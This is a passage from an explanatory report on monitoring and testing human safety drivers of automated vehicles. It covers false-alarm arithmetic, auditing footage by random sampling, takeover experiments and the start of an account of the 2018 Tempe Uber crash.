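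This is a better check than the pedals that train drivers learn to press without thinking, because the driver has to answer a question about the road. But the prompt itself may rouse her, so a correct answer shows only that she was alert just after the tone, and she may have been daydreaming just before it. Favaro and colleagues add that this boost to alertness does not last long. A missed prompt is also ambiguous, since drivers may ignore one whenever safety requires, and a driver who is watching a cyclist closely should.

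Another measure addresses drivers who do not realise that the ADS has switched off. The car alerts the driver whenever control passes to them. If the driver does nothing, the car can give a second alert, and if they still do not respond, it can notify support staff. This could have helped the driver in the earlier example whose foot brushed a pedal.

In principle, the combination is stronger than any single part, because someone can respond to a driver who neither notices nor reports fatigue. But these are recommendations, and Favaro and colleagues publish no figures for how many drowsy drivers the software or the raters catch, how often they are wrong, or how quickly a supervisor responds. They acknowledge that most research on such methods involves other tasks, and that more is needed to establish how well the methods work for people supervising an ADS.

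### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if lapses are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of a safety driver's minutes contain a lapse, and that the system flags 90% of those minutes and 5% of the others. Over 1,000 minutes, these rates give the following results.

| | Lapse | No lapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
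| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged minutes contain a real lapse, or about 27%. As a formula, the share of flags that are real is

(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27.

The system wrongly flags only a small share of attentive minutes, but there are 49 attentive minutes for every minute with a lapse, so only 27% of its flags mark real lapses. If the drivers improve and lapse in only 0.5% of minutes, that share falls to about 8%. At the original lapse rate, catching every lapse instead of 90% of them would raise the share only to 29%, whereas halving the false-flag rate would raise it to 42%.

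A company that punished drivers for every flag would be wrong nearly three times out of four. Counting each driver's flags would not solve the problem, because some drivers may get more false flags than others. If one driver's glasses double her false-flag rate to 10%, she will get 116 flags in 1,000 minutes, while an equally attentive colleague gets 67.

Human review helps a lot. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the real lapses and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. About 16 real lapses and 5 false ones remain, so 77% of the confirmed cases are real. If a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, the figure rises to 97%, but together the reviewers will have rejected more than 3 of the 18 real lapses. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since both may misread a driver who is looking down at the ADS display. Still, the benefit of independent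 judgments is a good reason to follow Waymo's recommendation not to tell reviewers which clips the software has flagged.

How much evidence a company needs should depend on what it intends to do. Calling a driver or offering a break does little harm, so a supervisor should act on a flag at once, even though it is probably false. Suspending a driver does much more harm and can wait until two reviewers have considered the video and the driver's explanation. However, drivers may start to ignore alerts if false ones are frequent, and in this example a false alert of some kind comes about every 15 minutes. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, aim to limit nuisance to the driver as well as risk.

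### Drivers' privacy

A camera that films a driver's face for a whole shift records more than lapses in attention. It may pick up signs of illness or poor sleep that the driver would not choose to share with an employer, and private conversations if it has a microphone. Drivers may also worry that a company will later use a camera installed for safety to monitor breaks or build a case for dismissal. Some of the suppliers and fleet operators whom Deans and colleagues interviewed were wary of seeming to spy on drivers. The researchers did not interview drivers, so this is second-hand evidence of what drivers object to.

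EU rules for the warning systems built into new cars address such concerns. The systems may not identify the driver from biometric data such as facial images, and they may continuously keep only the data they need to work. They must also operate as a closed loop, which Deans and colleagues interpret as a ban on sending data outside the vehicle. Such a ban could rule out sharing alerts with a fleet manager.

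Waymo's approach depends on sharing video of the driver, since remote raters cannot help a drowsy driver without seeing her. It also adjusts how often it prompts each driver according to her record. The argument for accepting this monitoring is that a safety driver is at work, supervising a machine that may fail, and may not recognise her own fatigue. Pedestrians have not agreed to take part in the test, and their claim to protection is stronger than any claim a person driving alone in a private car might have to be left unwatched.

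Footage can also protect drivers. Deans and colleagues heard that fleet drivers had become more accepting of monitoring because it helped them in disputes, although those cameras faced outwards. Video of the driver's face could show that she was watching the road when the car braked for no reason, or that a flag was false. She benefits only if she can get the footage, so a fair policy would give drivers access to any clip used against them.

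None of this justifies keeping all the footage or letting anyone watch it. The Waymo framework contains no rules on how long to keep video or who besides raters and supervisors may see it. A company could limit access to trained reviewers, record no sound, delete most footage quickly, and agree in writing with drivers on how it may use the rest. Keeping only the clips that the software flags would protect privacy best, but then nobody could discover the lapses it missed. Also keeping a small random sample of the other footage would let reviewers find some of those lapses, with a modest loss of privacy for drivers.

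## Auditing a sample of the footage

Live monitoring can interrupt a lapse, but alert counts do not show how often drivers lapse, because the software misses some lapses and flags some attentive moments. A company that stores its video can estimate the rate of lapses by having people watch randomly chosen clips. Studies of ordinary motorists provide good models. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) explains how the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute sampled and coded video from SHRP 2, the American study from which Petzoldt and colleagues later took their clips.

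### Defining a lapse that coders can see

Coders need a written definition of a lapse in attention before they watch the footage. For safety drivers, it might read: "The ADS is on, and for at least two seconds the driver's eyes are closed or directed away from the road, the mirrors and the ADS display." This covers microsleeps and most phone use, but not mind-wandering while the driver's eyes are on the road. An audit therefore estimates only the rate of visible lapses, and the true rate is probably higher.

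Definitions usually need revising after people use them. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Researcher Dictionary for Safety Critical Event Video Reduction Data* (2015) reached its second version within three months, after a study of how reliably coders applied it. Labels can also mislead readers. In the SHRP 2 data, "driver impairments" include anger and deafness as well as drowsiness, so Hankey and colleagues urge researchers to read the definitions before analysing the data. A company that publishes a lapse rate should also publish how it defines a lapse.

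The definition should also specify one instant in each clip at which coders record whether the driver was in a lapse. Counting every clip that contains any part of a lapse would overestimate the share of driving time spent in lapses, because a clip can catch the beginning or end of one. For example, if lapses last four seconds each and fill 1% of driving time, about 2.5% of six-second clips would contain at least part of one. Coders should use the rest of the clip to judge how long the lapse lasted. The SHRP 2 team used a similar reference point, one second before the end of each clip.

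### Listing the driving and drawing the clips

The company then uses vehicle logs to list every period in which a safety driver supervised the ADS. A list made from the video archive would miss any drive with a broken or covered camera. The SHRP 2 team initially excluded about 1.15% of its 6.56 million recordings, and over 70% of the excluded recordings had missing or unusable video. Many of those were probably equipment tests, but a driver can also block a camera on purpose.

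Missing video can matter more than anything in the sample. Suppose 5% of driving time has no usable footage, and the audit shows that lapses fill at most 1% of the rest. In the worst case, the driver was inattentive throughout the missing time, and the overall rate could be as high as

(0.95 × 1%) + 5% ≈ 6%.

The worst case is unlikely, but the company should report the missing share so that readers can make their own allowance.

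The SHRP 2 team randomly sampled 20,000 clips of ordinary driving, in proportion to how much each person drove, with at least one clip per driver. The team counted only driving above 5 mph, when a driver risks causing a crash. An audit of safety drivers should also include time spent waiting at lights with the ADS on, because the car may pull away at any moment.

### Coding without knowing the answer

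Coders should not see the driver's self-report, the software's flags or any complaint about the shift. If they know that a driver reported feeling exhausted, they may be too ready to see drooping eyelids. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, used painter's tape to hide information from coders. They filmed 30 commuters in cars with driver assistance to find out whether people behaved differently when it was on. Coders first recorded the driver's behaviour with the tape over the part of the monitor that showed whether the assistance was on. They then removed the tape and recorded the assistance status separately.

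SHRP 2 coders with previous experience usually spent about five days learning to code short clips of ordinary driving. They studied around 40 worked examples and had to score 90% on a test of 20 clips. Experienced staff then rechecked at least a quarter of each coder's work, and often half. Watching clips for rare lapses is a vigilance task, like the safety driver's own job. New coders could work only four hours a day, and everyone took a ten-minute break each hour to prevent errors from fatigue.

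In six rounds of tests, the coders who reviewed footage of ordinary driving matched the experts' answers 92% to 93% of the time. That high average covers 37 variables, some of them easy, and agreement on traffic density was only 68%, so a company should report agreement on lapses specifically.

Even then, simple percentages flatter coders when lapses are rare. Suppose two coders watch the same 300 clips and each records six lapses, but they agree on only three. They give the same answer for 294 clips, or 98%, mostly because nothing happened. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

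kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two coders who each pick 2% of clips at random would agree 96.08% of the time (0.02² + 0.98²), so

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49.

Strayer and colleagues required a kappa of at least 0.6 on their raw codes, so these two coders would have failed despite agreeing on 98% of clips. Strayer's team aimed to have two or more people code 40% of the videos, and reviewed significant disagreements as a group. An audit should do the same, but calculate kappa from the coders' answers before anyone discusses them.

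### What 300 clean clips can show

Suppose the coders find no lapse in 300 clips. If lapses fill a share *p* of driving time and the clips are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of clips gives almost the same answer. The company can then claim, with 95% confidence, that visible lapses took up no more than about 1% of driving time. If the coders had found six lapses, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

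Clips from the same shift are rarely independent. A driver who slept badly may be drowsy in several of them, and a driver on a busy route may be alert in all of them, so a tenth clip from one shift adds less information than a clip from a new one. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, which is 0 if clips from the same shift are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all show the same thing. With *m* clips per shift and a correlation of *r*, the sample is worth the number of clips divided by

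1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*.

If the company takes ten clips from each of 30 shifts and the correlation is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 300 clips then give about as much information as 107 independent clips, and the upper bound rises to about 2.8%. The table shows how the bound changes when the company spreads the 300 clips over more or fewer shifts.

| Clips per shift | Shifts sampled | Equivalent independent clips | 95% upper bound if no clip shows a lapse |
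|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 150 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 60 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 30 | 10 | 44 | 6.6% |

A company that takes ten clips from each shift would need 840 clips from 84 shifts to bring the bound back to 1%. Sampling more shifts usually costs less. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the company cannot check it using a sample with no lapses. It should take a value from earlier audits or report the bound for several values.

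The bound also assumes that coders notice every lapse. If they miss one in five, the 2.8% becomes about 3.4%. The bound applies to the fleet as a whole, not to each driver. If one driver in 30 lapses 10% of the time and the others never do, the fleet's rate is 0.33%, and there is a 35% chance that ten independent clips of that driver will show no lapses.

The audit doesn't require much footage. Three hundred six-second clips last half an hour in total, although coding them takes far longer. SHRP 2 coders needed three and a half to four hours for a test of 20 clips, or about 11 minutes a clip, because they recorded 37 variables. At that pace, 300 clips would take about 56 hours, but coding only lapses should be much faster.

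### Why crashes and alarms cannot give a rate

Many companies will find it more natural to review footage after a crash, an alarm or a complaint. This can explain what went wrong, but it leaves out the uneventful driving that makes up nearly all of a shift. Hankey and colleagues give the example of checking mirrors, which drivers do so often that it appears in many crash videos. Someone who watched only those videos might conclude that it causes crashes.

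A study for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US truck safety regulator, found that truck drivers were doing non-driving tasks in 60% of 4,452 crashes, near-crashes and other safety-critical events. That percentage covers only those events, so it doesn't show how much of their driving time they spent on such tasks. To judge whether the tasks added to the risk, the researchers also needed 19,888 clips of routine driving.

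A company that reviews 40 alarms and finds lapses in 24 of them likewise can't tell how often its drivers lapse. It could be 0.5% of the time or 5%. The share of alarms that turn out to be lapses, here 60%, depends partly on the alarm system's sensitivity, and a more sensitive setting could lower it even if the drivers behaved the same.

Event detectors also miss some crashes and near-crashes. The SHRP 2 team ran a dozen detection rules over 5.5 million recordings and confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, but expected that there were others it hadn't found. Its best rule, which looked for hard braking, picked out a genuine conflict only 22% of the time. That rule would also miss a safety driver who reads a message while the ADS drives smoothly, because the vehicle doesn't brake hard.

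### Adding targeted clips to a random sample

A company can still use its alarms to make an audit more efficient. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, an idea that *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) traces to Jerzy Neyman in 1938. They first collect easily obtained data on a whole population, then use it to decide where to make more laborious measurements. Here, software scans all the footage, and its alarms help determine which parts people check.

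The driver monitoring software in the invented example flagged 6.7% of driving minutes. Suppose reviewers watch 200 randomly chosen flagged minutes and 400 randomly chosen unflagged ones.

| | Share of all driving minutes | Minutes reviewed | Minutes with a lapse | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6.7% | 200 | 54 | 27% |
| Not flagged | 93.3% | 400 | 1 | 0.25% |

Pooling the two groups would give 55 lapses in 600 minutes, or 9%, which is far too high because the reviewers deliberately watched so many flagged minutes. The correct estimate weights each rate by its share of driving:

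(0.067 × 27%) + (0.933 × 0.25%) ≈ 2.0%.

If the minutes are independent, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a simple random sample of 600 minutes. But the rate for unflagged driving is based on only one lapse, and its 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 1.4%. Because unflagged minutes make up most of the driving, reviewers cannot skip them or watch only a few.

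The best mix of flagged and unflagged footage depends on what the company wants to measure. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025) notes that most earlier research designed samples to estimate a single quantity. If the software detects phone use well but drowsiness badly, the company would have reason to review a small sample of unflagged footage to measure phone use and a much larger one to measure drowsiness.

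### Does reviewing footage change behaviour?

A sample large enough to measure lapses may be too small to deter them. If a company has 1,000 hours of footage and draws 300 six-second clips, a 30-second look at a phone has only about a 0.3% chance of appearing in any of them. In the earlier model, a driver facing the mildest penalty for reporting a lapse is better off admitting it only if the chance of discovery is at least 2%. Reaching that would take about 2,000 clips, or 0.3% of the footage. A 20% chance would take about 22,000 clips, or 3.7%.

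Repeated lapses are easier to catch. A driver who looks at a phone 100 times during those 1,000 hours has about a 26% chance of appearing in at least one of the original 300 clips. These figures give the actual chance of discovery, which may differ from the chance drivers perceive. Researchers do not appear to have established what share of footage a company must check before drivers expect to be caught. Telling drivers how many clips reviewers watched last month would probably help.

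Evidence from commercial fleets suggests that coaching drivers after a review matters at least as much as recording them. NIOSH, the US research agency for workplace safety, tested monitoring systems that gave drivers in-vehicle feedback. When supervisors also coached drivers using video, risky driving fell significantly compared with a control group, and the improvement lasted through about three months of follow-up after the feedback and coaching stopped. In-vehicle feedback without coaching produced no overall decline.

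Truckinginfo reported on a Virginia Tech study of seven fleets, with 116 vehicles, 354 drivers and 3.8 million miles of driving. Researchers observed the drivers for a month, introduced monitoring and coaching for nine months, then withdrew the system and observed the drivers for two more months. In one fleet, the rate of severe events was down 64% during the programme and 73% after it ended; in another, it was down 37% and then 69%. Coaching worked better when it came within a week of an event, and sporadic coaching was less effective.

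Oddly, both fleets did better after the system was removed. Drivers may have formed lasting habits, but routes, seasons or staff may also have changed, and the article mentions no comparison fleet. It also gives results for only two of the seven fleets. The NIOSH study is stronger evidence because it had a control group. Neither source shows whether the benefit lasts a year.

These programmes may work less well for safety drivers. They mainly measured risky driving, which a truck driver controls directly, whereas a safety driver can be inattentive for an hour while the ADS drives perfectly. A company would have to coach drivers on lapses found in random clips as well as on events. It could then repeat the audit with the same definition and sampling method to see whether the rate of lapses fell.

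Cost is probably not the main obstacle for a company that already has cameras. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) priced video monitoring for trucks at $525 a vehicle, plus $40 a month for monitoring and coaching.

### Records that let outsiders check the audit

An outsider who reads "we audited our footage and found no lapses" needs to know that the company did not choose the sample to suit itself. If drivers lapse 1% of the time, 300 independent clips have about a 5% chance of showing no lapses. A company that secretly drew 20 such samples would have a 63% chance of finding at least one without lapses to publish. To prevent this, the company could give an outside body its complete list of driving periods, and that body could then supply the random number that determines the clips.

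The list should be checked against data that drivers and reviewers do not control, such as the vehicle's log of when the ADS was on. Each check should have a dated record of the clip, the coder, the original answer and any later correction. Otherwise a company can only assert that it made the checks, as with Uber's undocumented spot checks before the Tempe crash. For SHRP 2, Virginia Tech kept the data sets in their original form so that other researchers could see which data an analysis had used or left out.

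Reviewers should not report to whoever runs the test schedule. A manager who must meet a mileage target by Friday has a reason to judge a tired driver as relaxed. SHRP 2 relied largely on part-time student coders, who signed confidentiality agreements and worked on computers with no internet access or means of copying files. A developer could make a similar arrangement with an outside laboratory, which would also spare drivers from being watched by colleagues.

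Outsiders also need some raw video, because they cannot tell from a spreadsheet of codes whether a coder overlooked a phone. This conflicts with drivers' interest in having footage deleted. The company can limit the conflict by drawing the sample monthly and keeping all the footage only until the coders finish and the period for disputes ends. After that, it could keep the sampled clips under restricted access long enough for a regulator to recode some of them, and delete the remaining routine footage.

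There is little public guidance on auditing safety drivers' footage. A guide to automated trucking from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute includes test driver monitoring among its eight topics, but developers do not appear to publish audits of the footage. A regulator that wants an audit will probably have to specify its own sampling method, definition of a lapse and record requirements.

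## Testing whether the driver takes over in time

Footage of a driver watching the road doesn't show whether she would have braked. Testing that means giving drivers a problem the car won't solve and recording what they do. When researchers at Volvo did this with an obstacle on a test track, more than a quarter of the drivers hit it, and many of them had been watching the road ahead.

### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

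*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or on automated driving. Each person supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, an inflatable car or a full garbage bag lay in their lane. Drivers could glimpse it on a bend about 14 seconds before reaching it. The lead car then blocked their view until it swerved around the obstacle, which left them about three seconds to act.

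| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions and reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A short instruction to supervise, no reminders | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered away, only 1 of them before it braked |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual, and warnings for looking away | 5 hit the bag |
| 3 | 60 | A half-hour class on the car's limitations, and warnings for looking away; half the drivers also had to hold the wheel | 16 hit the bag or the inflatable car |

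Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers in the first experiment looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The reminders largely stopped this, but 21 of the 76 drivers in the other two experiments still crashed (28%, 95% interval roughly 19% to 39%), even though they had been told in the class that the car did not detect objects on the road. Holding the wheel did not help either, since 9 of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not.

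Most of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. They rated their trust in it at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided a crash. One said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

Watching the road clearly helps drivers avoid a crash, but it is not enough. In the second experiment, the five drivers who crashed watched the road throughout the last five seconds. In the third, about 38% of those who crashed glanced away during that time, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Victor and colleagues' summary, that drivers crashed with their eyes on the object, therefore slightly oversimplifies the result.

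We can't take the 28% as the share of failures that safety drivers miss. The participants were ordinary motorists in a car that had driven almost perfectly, whereas a safety driver knows that the software is unproven. They were on a track with a backup driver on board, and some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably have been harmless. Nobody met the same obstacle while driving by hand, so we don't know how many would have hit it anyway. On the other hand, safety drivers might miss more, because their shifts last for hours and the participants had supervised for only 30 minutes.

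In the first experiment, two of the six drivers who steered away did not know that they had done so. Ten others said they had felt an impulse to brake or steer, but did neither. Interviews alone would have missed the two who steered and suggested that the ten had responded.

### Spotting errors in a video

*Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States*, a doctoral dissertation (Stewart, 2026), gives a much lower estimate of what people notice. Stewart showed 62 volunteers four videos of ordinary driving online, 15.7 minutes in all. Boxes and symbols on the screen appeared to show software recognising road signs, and the volunteers had to press the space bar whenever the software missed a relevant sign or misread one. Stewart had planted seven such errors. He reports an average detection rate of 15% in the abstract and below 15% in the results chapter, so a typical participant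 caught about one error.

Roughly half the participants read beforehand that the software was very reliable, and the rest read that it was at an early stage and might have bugs. What they read made no clear difference to how many errors they caught. It also didn't matter whether the errors were spread through the videos or mostly bunched near the end. People who saw the spread-out errors pressed the bar far more often, 23 times on average compared with 6.5, but were no more accurate.

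Those 23 presses cast doubt on the whole result. If a press counted when it fell within a six-second window around an error, someone pressing 23 times at random would catch about 14% of the errors. Some participants may not have understood what counted as an error.

Stewart concludes that human oversight of self-driving vehicles is ineffective, which goes much too far. The volunteers came from social media and a university department, had no training as safety drivers, and risked nothing by missing a sign. More importantly, the software's errors had no consequences on the screen. When a real test vehicle misses a stop sign, it fails to slow down, and a driver can notice that without checking what the software recognised. Stewart says it would be hard to extrapolate from his experiment to real driving. The experiment is reasonable evidence that untrained people are bad at auditing a stream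 of software output, but it is a poor guide to whether safety drivers take over in time.

### When fewer failures make testing more dangerous

The share of failures that drivers miss matters because it multiplies the software's own failure rate. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, build a safety case for road tests, meaning a structured argument that the testing is safe enough, around this product:

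rate of unmitigated failures = rate of dangerous ADS failures × share the driver fails to handle.

A driver can fail to handle a problem by reacting too late or by doing the wrong thing. Koopman and Osyk argue that drivers tend to fail on a larger share of problems as the software improves, because people find it harder to stay ready for something that rarely happens. The danger to the public can therefore grow even as the software improves. Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical, as are the figures in this table.

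| Dangerous ADS failures | Share the driver misses | Unmitigated failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 miles | 0.5% | 1 per 20,000 miles |
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 50% | 1 per 200,000 miles |
| 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 80% | 1 per 1,250,000 miles |

Between the second and third rows, the software becomes ten times better, but the test becomes twice as dangerous. If the missed share had risen only to 10%, the risk would have stayed the same, and at 5% it would have halved. A driver can't miss more than 100% of failures, so the risk must eventually fall if the software keeps improving. Koopman and Osyk call the dangerous middle stretch the "valley of degraded supervision".

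According to a summary of Koopman and Osyk's *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a credible safety case has to show that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time, and handles failures adequately, and that the software's pattern of failures suits human supervision. Because of the last requirement, a company can't defend its testing just by showing that failures have become rare. Koopman and Osyk want companies to revisit the safety case as the software matures, and to make supervision stricter at the stage when many would be tempted to relax it.

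### Do drivers miss more when failures are rare?

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how steeply the share of failures that drivers miss rises, and nobody appears to have measured that for safety drivers. The share could rise because drivers look away more, expect the car to cope, or lose practice at taking over. The remaining failures may also be harder to recognise once engineers have fixed the obvious ones, so even a perfectly attentive driver would miss a larger share of them.

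The Volvo experiments fit the argument, because people who trusted the car more were more likely to crash. But all the cars were highly reliable, so the experiments don't show that drivers of less reliable cars would have done better. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and the group as a whole was no better at avoiding the bag than the drivers in the third experiment, whose car hadn't drifted. One recent failure may not be enough to restore people's vigilance, though the two groups also had different training.

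Victor and colleagues also cite a review by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 studies, mostly from fields such as aviation and process control. As automation did more of the work, people became less aware of what was going on and found it harder to recover when the automation failed. This supports the general idea, but how much a system does differs from how often it fails.

Some evidence conflicts with this. In the autopilot experiment by Gouraud and colleagues, people's minds wandered about as often with the less reliable version as with the more reliable one. Some people also stay attentive even when a system allows them not to. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams, in sessions averaging 73 minutes (*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*). The assessors believed that drivers should always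 know what was around them, and took over 43 times without any request from the system. However, the researchers had asked them to monitor the system and keep describing their thoughts aloud, which would help anyone stay alert.

These results and the earlier evidence on complacency make some rise more likely than not. A jump from 1% to 20% is only an illustration. A company could measure its own figure by repeating the same planned faults with comparable drivers as its software improves.

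### Planned faults, simulators and replays

On a closed course, a company can create a dangerous failure without endangering the public. It would choose faults that its software has produced before, such as failing to yield at a junction, and decide beforehand what counts as a successful takeover. The driver would supervise the car long enough to get bored, and the fault would then occur at a time she couldn't predict. A soft target or a second set of controls would protect her if she missed it. Afterwards, before showing her any data, the researchers would ask her what she had noticed, which would also test her self-report.

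The number of trials limits what a company can claim. If 20 drivers each face one fault and all of them handle it, the true missed share could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for clips without lapses. With one dangerous failure per 10,000 miles, a missed share of 14% would mean about one unmitigated failure per 71,000 miles. To rule out a missed share above 1%, the company would need about 300 trials without a miss. Repeating the fault with the same 20 drivers would be cheaper, but they would soon learn to expect it.

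Simulators make more trials affordable and allow collisions that would be unsafe even on a track, but many simulator studies test something easier than a safety driver's job. Much of the research that Bazilinskyy and colleagues review concerns takeover requests, where the car alerts the driver to take over. A test vehicle may give no warning because its software hasn't detected the problem. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* covers such failures, but participants supervised the simulated car in trials with only 15 seconds of driving, so we can learn little from it about the fourth hour of a shift.

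Response times measured in a simulator also don't transfer directly to the road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite studies in which people responded faster in real vehicles than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. A company should therefore compare at least some of its simulator results with results from a track.

Researchers also need to look at what happens after the driver takes control, because a driver can grab the wheel promptly and still steer into a cyclist. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people steered less steadily around an obstacle after taking over from automatic steering. Another study that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite found that drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road as much as they normally would when driving.

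Engineers can replay a takeover that happened on the road by loading the vehicle's log into a simulation, removing the driver's braking or steering, and letting the ADS continue. If the simulated car stops safely, the takeover was probably unnecessary, but if it hits something, the driver probably prevented a crash. Engineers can also delay the driver's action in half-second steps to find out how much later she could have acted and still avoided a crash.

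Replaying a log to judge whether a takeover was necessary requires guessing how other people would have acted, because the log can't show what a pedestrian would have done if the car had kept coming. A company that assumes pedestrians always get out of the way will find few necessary takeovers. Companies should try several assumptions and report how the results change.

Replays and crash records together can give a rough estimate of the share of dangerous failures that drivers miss in real driving. Suppose a fleet had 50 takeovers and one collision that the driver failed to prevent, and replays show that 4 of the takeovers prevented a collision. Drivers then missed one of five dangerous failures, or 20%. But with so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The estimate also leaves out failures that nobody corrected but that happened to end harmlessly, such as running a red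 light at an empty junction. Engineers would have to search the logs for those.

### What a reaction time leaves out

A company may calculate reaction times from its disengagement records to try to show that its drivers were attentive. The result depends heavily on when timing starts and stops. In this invented example, a test vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The ADS starts to steer towards a parked van |
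| 1.4 s | The ADS detects a fault and sounds an alert |
| 2.0 s | The driver grips the wheel |
| 2.2 s | The log records the switch to manual driving |
| 2.6 s | The car begins to move away from the van |

The driver grips the wheel 0.6 seconds after the alert, during which the car travels about 8 metres. The car changes direction 2.6 seconds after the first wrong movement, having travelled about 36 metres. A company could call either interval the reaction time, but the longer one better describes the danger to someone standing by the van.

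Where the system gave no alert, as in the assessors' 43 unprompted takeovers, somebody has to decide afterwards when the problem began. An engineer who works for the developer may choose the moment the danger became obvious instead of the moment an attentive driver could first have seen it. A time the driver noted from memory is even weaker evidence. Even an automatic record of the switch to manual control needs interpreting, because people sometimes disengage a system by accident. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one private driver explained that if the car jerks the wheel while your hands are on it, the system switches off. An accidental disengagement like this could look like an instant reaction. A driver whose employer wants her to delay takeovers would seem slow even if she was watching closely.

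The most serious gap in reaction-time data is the failures a driver never notices, because they produce no reaction time. Suppose a driver faces ten dangerous failures and responds after 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.7, 2.4 and 2.6 seconds. Her average is 1.3 seconds. If she becomes less attentive and misses the three she responded to most slowly, the average of the remaining seven is 0.9 seconds, so she appears faster even though she now misses 30% of dangerous failures.

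A better measure is the share of all known dangerous failures in which the driver acted before a fixed deadline, with every missed failure counted against her. With a 2-second deadline, this driver would have gone from 80% to 70%. Planned faults make this easy to calculate because the researchers know how many there were. Disengagement records, including those that companies send to regulators, can't be used to find the total.

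### Surprise tests and their risks

Drivers who know they are being tested will probably try harder than usual. Passing an announced test therefore shows what a driver can do, but gives little evidence of how she usually performs. A failure is more informative, because a driver who misses a fault while trying her best is unlikely to do better on an ordinary shift.

Researchers can reduce the problem by concealing the test's purpose or timing. Victor and colleagues told participants that the study was about their experience of automated driving, and afterwards asked them not to tell their colleagues the truth. This would work only briefly among safety drivers at one company, who would soon hear about the garbage bag from each other. A company could instead tell drivers that planned faults will occur, but not when.

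Planting dangerous faults on public roads would be hard to defend. If drivers miss 20% of them, 100 planted faults would produce 20 unmitigated failures, as many as a million miles of ordinary testing would produce at the earlier example's rate of one per 50,000 miles. Other road users could fairly object that test vehicles already expose them to enough risk.

A test can keep the surprise and remove most of the danger. For a future experiment, Stewart proposes a car with a hidden safety driver who has a second set of controls and plays the part of the ADS. After a long period of faultless driving, the car would approach intersections controlled by the researchers and appear to misread a sign. Bazilinskyy and colleagues have already run a version of this in traffic. Their participants sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a professional drove from the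 front. But participants knew that the automated system was simulated, and a safety driver who suspects that someone else is driving may relax.

On ordinary shifts, a company could introduce faults that are harmless if the driver misses them, such as the display showing the wrong speed limit while the car obeys the right one. These would test whether the driver is checking the system, but not whether she would brake for a child. Some drivers would notice the fault but see no reason to act, so they would need a simple way to report it, such as a button.

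Frequent planned faults might improve supervision, since drivers would no longer go for weeks without anything to catch. The benefit could be short-lived, as it was for the people checking code in *Looks Fine to Me*, who became less watchful again after seeing a correct result. If drivers watch more carefully because a planned fault may come at any time, their results apply only while the testing programme is running, and a company that ends the programme can't keep citing them.

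## Checking a driver's account after a crash: Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, told federal investigators that she had not been using her phones. They could check this against video of her face, the vehicle's log and a streaming company's records, which together contradicted her account. But the evidence did not answer every question, and her lawyers later gave a different account of what she had been looking at.

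The fullest source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents to prevent others and does not assign blame. The Tempe police separately investigated whether anyone had committed a crime.

### What the driver said

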